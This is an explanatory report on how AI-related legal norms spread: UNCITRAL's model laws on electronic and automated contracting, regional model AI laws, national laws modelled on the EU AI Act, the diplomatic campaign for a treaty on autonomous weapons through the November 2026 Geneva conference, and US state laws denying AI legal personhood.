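A government can also adopt a norm by copying a statute, without signing or ratifying a treaty. Some international bodies write model laws for governments to copy. The most widely copied model laws on the use of computers deal with trade, and no model law on AI has been copied nearly as widely. Legislatures also copy ordinary foreign statutes, most often the EU's AI Act in the case of recent AI laws.

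### How UNCITRAL makes a model law

The UN General Assembly founded the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) in 1966 to bring national trade laws closer together. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting took six years from proposal to adoption, according to UNCITRAL's official guide to the law (2025). In 2018 Czechia proposed that the commission's staff follow legal developments on AI and on smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). A working group of government delegates took up the subject in 2022. It collected the relevant rules from earlier UNCITRAL texts, drew general principles from them and discussed these with people who design and use automated systems. The staff then turned the principles into articles.

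The commission adopted the model law by consensus in July 2024. That December the General Assembly recommended that all states "give favourable consideration" to it, in a resolution that Vietnam coordinated, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnamese-coordinated resolution on Model Law on Automated Contracting approved*.

Consensus was easier to reach than it would have been for a treaty. When delegates disagreed about whether a provision was necessary, they put it in square brackets to mark it as optional for legislatures. The guide explains each article, and UNCITRAL asks states to report when they use the text.

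### The 1996 law on electronic commerce

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce on 12 June 1996. At the time, many national laws required a contract or record to be "in writing", "signed" or "original", and judges could not be sure whether an email or a computer file qualified. Under the model law, a court may not refuse to recognise information merely because it is electronic. The model law also sets out when an electronic message can replace a paper document.

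UNCITRAL lists laws based on or influenced by this text in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions, and its guide to the 2024 law gives the number of states as over 90. South Korea passed its law in 1999, and India and Mexico followed in 2000. Ten states have joined the list since 2020, not counting those that replaced earlier versions, most recently the Marshall Islands in 2025.

The count of 171 jurisdictions overstates the law's international spread. Sixty-six of them are Canadian provinces and territories or parts of the United States, including every US state except New York. They adopted uniform statutes that Canadian and American law commissioners had drafted in 1999 under UNCITRAL's influence. UNCITRAL also warns that its list is only indicative, because states can depart from the model and UNCITRAL can list only the laws it knows about.

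Even so, few international texts on technology have reached so many statute books. One reason is that the model law solved a problem most countries shared without requiring a new regulator or giving companies a reason to lobby against it. UNCITRAL describes its texts on electronic commerce as "enabling" rather than regulating. A country also gained more from the model law as its trading partners adopted it, because an electronic contract is most useful when courts on both sides of a border accept it.

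The Commonwealth also helped its members by producing its own version in 2002. UNCITRAL gave Bahrain and Kiribati drafting help, according to eTrade for all's *UNCITRAL*. UNCITRAL's texts became the template for electronic transactions laws in the Pacific. Trade agreements also refer to these texts, which gives governments another reason to use them.

When UNCITRAL adopted the 2024 model law, its 2005 convention on electronic contracts was in force in 18 states, but more than 30 had put the convention's main provisions into their own laws. Some governments evidently wanted the rules without taking on the international obligation.

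Not all later model laws have been as successful as the 1996 law. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, notes that Canada has adopted none of the later ones. A staff paper for the commission's 2026 session says that adoption of its electronic commerce texts "remains uneven" (UNCITRAL, 2026).

### A contract that no human reviewed

The 2024 model law deals with contracts that computer systems can make or carry out without a human checking each step. It covers both simple programs that always give the same output for the same input and AI systems whose output nobody can fully predict.

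Suppose a hotel lets an AI purchasing agent, which it rents from a software company, buy its supplies. The agent orders 4,000 towels instead of 40, and the wholesaler's own system accepts the order. Under the model law, a court would work through these questions:

1. *Is the contract valid?* Article 5 prevents the court from rejecting the contract solely because no human reviewed the order. The court can still reject it on other grounds, such as a law that forbids automated sales of certain goods.
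2. *Whose order was it?* Under Article 7, any procedure that the hotel and the wholesaler agreed on decides this, such as the rules of a trading platform. Without one, the order belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, which here is the hotel. The software company does not become the buyer by running the agent.
3. *Does the mistake change that?* No. The hotel cannot disown the order solely because the result was unexpected.
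4. *Can the wholesaler insist on the sale?* This depends partly on whether the country has enacted Article 8, which is optional. Under that article, the wholesaler cannot rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it. An order a hundred times the usual size would be strong evidence on the second condition.
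5. *Who pays for any loss?* The country's ordinary law decides this, including its rules on mistakes. The model law also leaves open whether the hotel has a claim against the software company.

### Contracts without personhood for AI

The guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that a system has a will of its own. An AI system can therefore produce a binding offer without being a party to the contract.

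This weakens one practical argument for giving AI systems company-style legal personhood, that somebody must be bound when software makes a deal. In the towel example, the hotel is bound, and unlike the agent, it has assets the wholesaler can claim. This doesn't affect the argument for personhood based on the possibility that AI systems suffer.

Attribution will be harder when several people share control of a system. The guide lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. These factors could identify different people if, for example, a customer gave an agent a vague instruction and left it running for months while a platform kept changing its settings. Contract law may also require courts to decide what a party knew or intended. The drafters considered a rule for determining this from the system's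 design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges.

The sentence denying legal personality is in the guide, not in the articles, so a parliament that enacts all ten articles would make AI personhood unnecessary for ordinary contracts without prohibiting it. UNESCO's recommendation opposes personhood more directly.

The model law gives people no new rights. Delegates considered requiring businesses to disclose information, such as the fact that a customer is dealing with a machine, but left this to other laws. Consumer protection, data protection and AI rules continue to apply, and under Article 10 a shop cannot normally excuse a breach by blaming its chatbot.

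### Mauritius and the Commonwealth package

No country appears to have enacted the 2024 model law yet. All the model law enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) recorded for 2025 were of three older texts. Two years is too short to call this a failure, since the earliest dates listed for the 1996 law are from 1999.

Mauritius has come close to enacting the 2024 model law. Parliament of Mauritius' *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) bars challenges to contracts made by "automated message systems" if the only ground is that no human reviewed them. That term and most of the clause come from UNCITRAL's 2005 convention, which Mauritius has not joined, according to UNCITRAL's status table (2026). The clause also covers contracts that such systems perform, as an optional paragraph in the model law does. But the act has no rule on attribution, which is the most important part of the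 model law, so it is better evidence that Mauritius copied the convention than that it copied the model law. The government must still set a date for the act to take effect.

UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting may spread more easily as part of a larger package. In September 2025 the Commonwealth replaced its 2002 model law with one that combines UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the rules on automated contracting, in a single bill. *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2025) also covers electronic signatures, digital identity and electronic documents of title. UNCITRAL is preparing a similar combined text, and at its July 2026 session it decided to do further work on both consolidation and automated contracting, according to eTrade for all. A small justice ministry may find one bill easier to manage than six, and its country could then enact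 rules on AI contracts that it would not have introduced separately.

### Model AI laws from regional parliaments

Two regional assemblies have drafted model laws on AI in general. Neither can make law for its member countries, so their texts have effect only if national parliaments use them.

The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, began its model law on AI with an outline (IPA CIS, *Concept of Model Law on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, 2023). A research institute in Belarus developed the text. The working group discussed comments from Russia's digital ministry and from Sberbank, a large Russian bank that develops AI (IPA CIS, *Work Continues on Draft Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, 2024). Parliamentarians from eight countries attended the committee meeting that approved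 the draft in March 2025 (IPA CIS, *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use*, 2025).

The full assembly adopted the law that spring, in the same session as a model law on radioactive waste (IPA CIS's *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session*). The Belarusian institute said the text would go to the member parliaments for use in national legislation (UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly*, 2025).

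The debate over the CIS law covered both meanings of AI rights norms. In *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025) discussed human rights and discrimination as well as legal personality and liability. They wrote before the assembly adopted the text, and expected a model law to prepare the way for comprehensive national regulation.

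Kazakhstan is the best place to look for the CIS law's influence. Its parliamentarians took part in the committee's work, and its president signed a national AI law in November 2025, about seven months after the assembly adopted the model. The timing alone is not good evidence that Kazakhstan copied the CIS text, because Kazakh deputies had started on their own bill before the model was final, and ideas may have passed between the two drafts in either direction. The uses that the Kazakh law bans also closely resemble those banned by the EU's AI Act.

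The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) meets in Panama and brings together delegations from national legislatures. Its committees on education, public security and health were scheduled to discuss progress on a model law on AI on 7 March 2024, according to PARLATINO (2024). Decisiones Panamá's *PARLATINO analiza borrador de ley modelo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) reported concern that people sometimes use AI to damage the honour of individuals and institutions, a rights issue that Latin American constitutions often address explicitly.

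That committee stage is the last confirmed step for the Parlatino text, and no national law is known to follow it. The drafters had modest resources. PARLATINO's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) credits a support team that included a legal adviser, a programmer and two university students on work placements. *El desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial*, by Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi, describes Latin America's debates on AI regulation as fragmented because the region has no common strategy. A model law could help fill that gap, but only if national legislators preferred it to the European text many of them were already reading.

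General AI laws are also harder to copy than UNCITRAL's texts. Existing courts can apply a rule on electronic contracts, but an AI law needs a regulator with technical staff, and its drafters must decide which uses to forbid and which companies will bear the cost. National governments disagree about these choices, so the drafters of a regional text must either adopt some governments' positions over others' or keep the wording vague.

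### What four countries took from the EU's AI Act

Legislators outside the EU have used its AI Act as a model law, though the EU did not write it as one. The act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit checks, must manage the risks, document how the systems work, make human oversight possible and show that the systems meet the rules before selling them. The act also requires labels on some AI-generated content and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

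South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since passed general AI laws. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

| | South Korea | Brazil (Senate bill) | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect | January 2026 | Not applicable | March 2026 | January 2026 |
| Stricter duties for riskier systems | Yes, for "high-impact" AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
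| Labels for AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banned uses | None | Yes, including social scoring by public authorities | Yes, including the use of AI to exploit vulnerable people | Yes, close to the EU's list |
| Notable addition or change | Low fines, of at most 30 million won (about $20,000) | Payment for copyrighted material used to train AI | A national fund for AI development | A state-backed national AI platform |

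Sorting AI by risk and labelling its output spread to all four, but the EU's bans and heavy penalties spread less. South Korea omitted the bans, and its maximum fine is a tiny fraction of the EU's, which can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. South Korea also requires extra safety measures only for models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

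Sorting AI systems by risk is weak evidence of copying, because regulators already sort medicines and aircraft that way. Kazakhstan's bans are better evidence, because they cover manipulation, social scoring and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political views, all of which are on the EU's list of banned practices. Kazakh legislators also changed what they borrowed. The EU bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, while Kazakhstan generally bans inferring emotions without consent. The EU's rule may better protect an employee who feels unable to refuse a manager's request.

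Brazil's bill would give individuals more rights than the AI Act alone does. People significantly affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest the outcome and request human review. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation, but in the EU the rights to contest an automated decision and have a human reconsider it come mainly from the GDPR. Brazil's senators put all three rights in one bill, and the country's data protection law already gave people a right to seek review of automated decisions.

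None of these laws gives AI systems legal personhood. They place duties on the companies and public bodies that develop or use AI, and Vietnam's law includes the principle that AI must not replace human authority and responsibility. Laws that copy the AI Act thus spread the assumption that AI systems are products, even though the act has no clause on personhood.

Regional research confirms the EU's influence on the debate in Latin America. *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (2025) reports that the AI Act became established as a reference model while the United States was debating a moratorium on regulation. Chile's drafters compared foreign approaches and took both the EU's rules and UNESCO's recommendation into account. But legislators can use the AI Act as a checklist and still reject its more expensive requirements.

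The Brussels effect partly explains why governments copy the EU's AI Act, but the EU does not reward them for doing so. Their stronger reason is that the act is a complete text, with definitions and lists that their own drafters would need years to write.

### The EU postpones its own rules

The EU's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay these duties until December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

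Kazakhstan's president signed its AI law two days before the Commission made that proposal, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one three weeks after the proposal. No company had yet had to meet the EU's high-risk duties, so neither legislature could have been copying a proven success, which counts against learning as an explanation. The timing also suggests that the EU's hesitation did not stop countries that were already close to passing a law.

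The EU's delay could matter more in countries that are still debating their AI laws. Brazilian companies that want a lighter law can now say that even the EU found its timetable unworkable. Supporters of the bill can reply that the EU changed the dates but kept the high-risk duties. South Korea's law took effect on schedule, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, which gives companies some of the same relief as a postponement.

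Some of the countries that copied the EU may enforce comparable rules before it does. Vietnam gave AI systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. The longer period ends in September 2027, three months before the EU's first high-risk duties are due to apply. Vietnam's regulators will have to decide what makes a high-risk system acceptable without finished European standards or European enforcement to copy.

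## The coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons

A country's laws cannot protect its people from another country's weapons. Since 2013, campaigners have therefore sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. By November 2026, nearly a hundred governments supported negotiations or were open to them, but negotiations had not begun because the UN forum for these weapons decides by consensus and some military powers objected.

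### Human control as a rights norm

Supporters of the treaty want a norm that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, the phrase used in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). They treat human control as a rights norm because they think people's lives, dignity and access to justice depend on it.

Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and the law of war forbids attacks on civilians. Suppose an army sends out a drone to destroy any military truck it finds in a district over the next six hours. The drone might mistake a truck full of flour for a military one, or identify a military truck correctly but miss the family sheltering behind it. A soldier watching the target could call off the attack.

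The argument from dignity applies even if an autonomous weapon never makes a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, because it cannot understand what it means to take a life. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (Irish Times, 2026) reported a similar warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". But an artillery shell has no understanding of its victims either, so supporters of the argument need to explain why choosing victims by software is worse than not choosing them at all.

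Accountability is a more practical concern. A court can usually convict someone of a war crime only if that person intended the harm or knew it would happen. If a drone attacks a clinic because of an unforeseen error, the commander who launched it and the engineer who trained it may both lack that intent or knowledge, which would leave the victims' families with nobody to prosecute.

Most supporters would allow some autonomy in weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow the rest under human supervision, with limits on what kinds of target they attack and on where and how long they operate. Under these rules, a ship could keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

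### The case that existing law is enough

The law of war already requires an army to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon it uses. Opponents of a treaty conclude that it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot meet these rules, and that there is no need to ban the rest. They add that a machine does not panic or seek revenge, and might hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier.

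Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Russia made the argument from existing law at the November 2026 conference and cited its earlier paper asking for a balance between humanitarian concerns and defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting in mind.

The opponents are right that an indiscriminate attack is illegal whoever or whatever carries it out. But the existing rules do not specify how much a person must know about a target before a weapon strikes it, or how long the weapon may search for targets unsupervised. Two armies could keep very different amounts of human control and both claim to comply. Supporters therefore have a good case for more exact rules, even if one rejects the argument from dignity.

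The definition of an autonomous weapon also limits what a treaty could cover. Israel and the United States have used AI to help choose targets in Gaza and Iran. If a person approves each strike, such a system does not attack without human intervention, so the treaty might not apply to it.

### From the first Geneva talks to the General Assembly

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, began its public campaign in April 2013. Governments took up the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons through separate protocols. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a group of governmental experts (GGE), which any party can attend.

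The CCW seemed a sensible place to start because the main military powers belong to it and it had banned a new weapon before. In 1995 its members prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. But its members treat consensus as unanimity, so a single government can block a decision.

Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, reported that the United States and Russia had thwarted a move towards binding restrictions in August 2018. The 2021 review conference, the CCW's main five-yearly meeting, also failed to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, Russia also used the consensus rule that year to block action on incendiary weapons and even a mention of cluster munitions.

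Some campaigners wanted to leave the Geneva talks. Verity Coyle told Fortune (2021) that the sixty or so countries in favour of a ban should decide to start a parallel process that does not require consensus. Human Rights Watch (2022) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic also called for negotiations elsewhere, since the talks were "going nowhere".

Austria and other supporters chose a middle course and took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority and includes states outside the CCW. They did not ask it to negotiate a treaty. These are the votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a seat:

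| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva group's text, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

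The full Assembly then adopted each resolution with slightly different totals. In 2024 the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* says the treaty has "166 countries in favour", a figure that appears to come from this vote. But the resolution called only for consultations, which a government could support without wanting a treaty. Support fell slightly as the resolutions came closer to calling for negotiations, and in 2025 the United States voted against for the first time.

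### The coalition in 2026

The votes in New York ran alongside a new effort in Geneva. In 2023 the CCW's members had told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government briefing. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it after each session.

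In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW and could vote there, which made them a majority of its members.

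The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the agreed definition of the weapons as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch saw some positive elements in the report, but other supporters complained that the United States and Russia had weakened it.

At a forum in New York later that month, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the forum's sponsors as six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC, The Elders (a group of former leaders) and the institute itself, which also opposes legal personhood for AI.

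Fifty states called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain did not join the call.

More than a third of the UN's members now wanted negotiations. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm reaches its tipping point once a third of states have adopted it, but these governments did not yet have a treaty to adopt.

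### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The main advocates of a binding treaty were three European states (Austria, Belgium and Ireland), three Latin American ones (Brazil, Mexico and Panama) and New Zealand. They wanted it within a year, but a proposal with wider support set a deadline of 2028.

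By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument, though Jurist describes them more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The count was far above September's 76. If nearly all of the 98 were parties to the CCW, they exceeded the 86 states that make up two thirds of its membership. A two-thirds majority could adopt a treaty at the Rome conference on the criminal court, but in Geneva it could not open talks on one.

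Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the text changed:

| Time | What was on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiation of a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same proposal, with weaker alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" in square brackets |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
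| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiation of an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force undecided |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference ended on 21 November. According to Jurist, the draft final document gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. The parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

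The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because the group must now produce an instrument rather than a list of its elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press that it was a "significant achievement" but could be viewed positively or negatively (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Its disappointment seems justified, since the group must still work by consensus and any party can block binding rules in 2028, as it could in 2026.

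### Who blocked the stronger text

The reports disagree about who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, gives a similar account. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had been filibustering, while American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

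Jurist blames opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces an extract from the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo that names only the United States among the opponents. The Associated Press reports that activists accused both countries, but that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia".

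The conference took no vote that could settle the question, and the decisive bargaining happened in private. Løvold's account makes the reports easier to reconcile. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By the last night, Russia and the United States had both weakened the text over several days, and it no longer promised a binding treaty. Russia then reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia therefore seems responsible for the final weakening of the text, and both countries for the earlier changes. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific enough that other delegates could contradict it if it were wrong.

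Russia's refusal may also have spared other governments the need to object. The Guardian reported that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet two weeks earlier it had listed France and Germany among the 50 states calling for a negotiating mandate. The two governments may have changed their minds, or they may have wanted negotiations without committing to a binding result. A consensus rule makes it hard to tell, because a doubtful government can stay quiet while a more determined one uses its veto.

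### How two earlier coalitions left the consensus forum

Campaigners against landmines faced the same obstacle in 1996, when a CCW review conference restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the governments by inviting them back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and the states that wanted a ban negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997.

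The Oslo conference could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, but withdrew its proposals after finding too little support. In December, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode until a child or farmer disturbs them. After CCW states failed to agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. According to the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), participants in February 2007 committed to a binding treaty by 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They left the decision about which weapons this covered for later. A conference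 in Dublin adopted the treaty in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010.

Both coalitions worked in much the same way:

1. A few middle-sized governments announced a goal and a deadline, working closely with the ICRC and an NGO coalition.
2. They invited every state that accepted the goal, so opponents of any ban had little reason to come.
3. They adopted rules that allowed a vote, which meant that a government asking for an exception had to persuade others.
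4. They opened the finished treaty to all states and set a fairly low threshold for entry into force, forty ratifications for landmines and thirty for cluster munitions.

The drafters still made concessions. The cluster munitions treaty exempts some weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet can detect a single target and disable itself. It also lets members fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions, which mattered to allies of the United States.

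### What the treaties achieved without the major powers

The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Even so, landmine treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and cluster munitions treaty members finished destroying their declared stocks in December 2023. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though they later rose with new wars.

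The landmine ban may have influenced the United States too. The country hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and for years it moved its policy closer to the treaty. But it never accepted a legal duty to follow the ban. It began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in November 2024 it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines as well. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. The treaties most changed the conduct of the states that joined them, and offered little protection to people facing the army of a state that had not joined.

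Some members have since left these treaties because they fear Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine cannot leave the landmine treaty during the war, because a withdrawal by a state in armed conflict takes effect only when the conflict ends. It instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

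The withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that a ban that the main military powers have not joined is weakest among countries that expect to fight one of those powers. About 160 states remain in the treaty, so the norm has not collapsed.

### Whether the same move would work for autonomous weapons

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from autonomous weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere. Speed is one reason. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, the time that one took from Oslo to Dublin.

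A new forum would also admit the roughly 65 UN members outside the CCW. On the last day in Geneva, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over their exclusion. A conference that can vote would not have to give up prohibitions to satisfy one government.

The first argument against leaving is the military value of autonomous weapons. Many officers thought landmines were of limited use, and most armies lost little by giving them up. Autonomy is becoming more useful, partly because of electronic jamming. When an enemy jams the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, the attack usually fails, but a drone that can finish the attack on its own may still hit the target. Countries that expect to need such drones are unlikely to join a ban merely because others have.

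Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for landmines, which inspectors can count and watch soldiers destroy. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone waits for human approval, and a software update could change that overnight. Campaigners can reply that the many armies that want to obey the law would still have rules to follow, and prosecutors would have a standard to apply.

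Campaigners against landmines could show governments thousands of survivors. The Associated Press reports that activists know of some attacks by drones that chose their own targets, but that armies have not deployed such drones widely. Governments may find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers, but they also feel less public pressure to do so.

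The United States, Russia, China and India all accepted the CCW's weaker rules on landmines, and those rules continued to bind them after other states agreed on a ban. This suggests that supporters of the CCW are wrong to fear that a separate treaty on autonomous weapons would let the major powers ignore the subject. The coalition could likewise start its own negotiations while the Geneva group works until 2028, though small foreign ministries would struggle to staff both.

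The coalition probably has enough states to conclude a treaty outside the CCW. The treaty's impact would depend less on Russia, which would almost certainly stay out, than on countries that make and export advanced weapons, such as Turkey, South Korea, France and Germany. France and Britain, both former landmine producers, backed the landmine ban in 1997. No comparable group of arms producers has yet offered to give up autonomous weapons.

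The General Assembly could also host the negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A UN conference adopted that treaty by 122 votes to 1, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Under the Assembly, every country could take part and decisions could be made by majority vote, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons have so far left negotiations to the talks in Geneva.

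## US state laws that deny AI systems legal personhood

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have each passed a law denying AI systems legal personhood, and legislators in at least eight other states have proposed one. These laws concern the rights of AI systems themselves, unlike a treaty on autonomous weapons. Sponsors of the earliest ones mainly wanted to keep rivers, forests and farm animals from gaining legal rights, and AI was a minor concern.

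### Legal rights for nature

In 1972 the American legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed that forests and rivers should have rights that a guardian could defend in court. Tamaqua Borough, a small Pennsylvania town, first put the idea into a local ordinance in 2006. The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, an American activist group, helped write the ordinance and then advised the assembly that drafted Ecuador's new constitution. In 2008 Ecuador became the first country to give nature constitutional rights.

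New Zealand adopted the idea through settlements with Māori communities, and its parliament made the Te Urewera forest a legal person in 2014 and the Whanganui River in 2017. Judges also spread the norm. Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights in 2016, and in March 2017 a high court in northern India cited the Te Urewera law when it declared Himalayan glaciers and rivers legal persons.

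Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) cites a count of six countries, about seven tribal nations and about fifty US municipalities with some form of rights for nature. The American ordinances have had little legal force. A federal court struck down one in Toledo, Ohio, in 2020. The same year, Florida barred its local governments from granting such rights, after residents of Orange County tried to secure them for two rivers. Idaho went further in 2022 and tried to rule out personhood for nature altogether.

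### From Idaho to Tennessee

Tammy Nichols, a Republican member of Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced the first exclusion bill in February 2022. Nichols told a committee that the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared personhood for animals would interfere with its business. Nobody was seeking personhood for non-humans in Idaho, and Nichols called the bill "proactive".

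The first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably included humans and companies. A replacement, HB 720, added the word "nonhuman" and protected existing companies. Sponsors brought up AI in a story about a planned Texas brothel that was supposedly about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman considers this and several of their other examples apocryphal. The bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

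North Dakota's original bill went further than Idaho's and would have denied personhood even to corporations and government bodies. Legislators removed the ban and in April 2023 enacted a general definition of "person". Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) called the result a ban on AI personhood. Liebman more accurately describes it as a rule for interpreting the state's statutes. The definition leaves out AI systems but does not forbid anyone to grant them personhood. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces the bill to fears that digital systems would replace human government.

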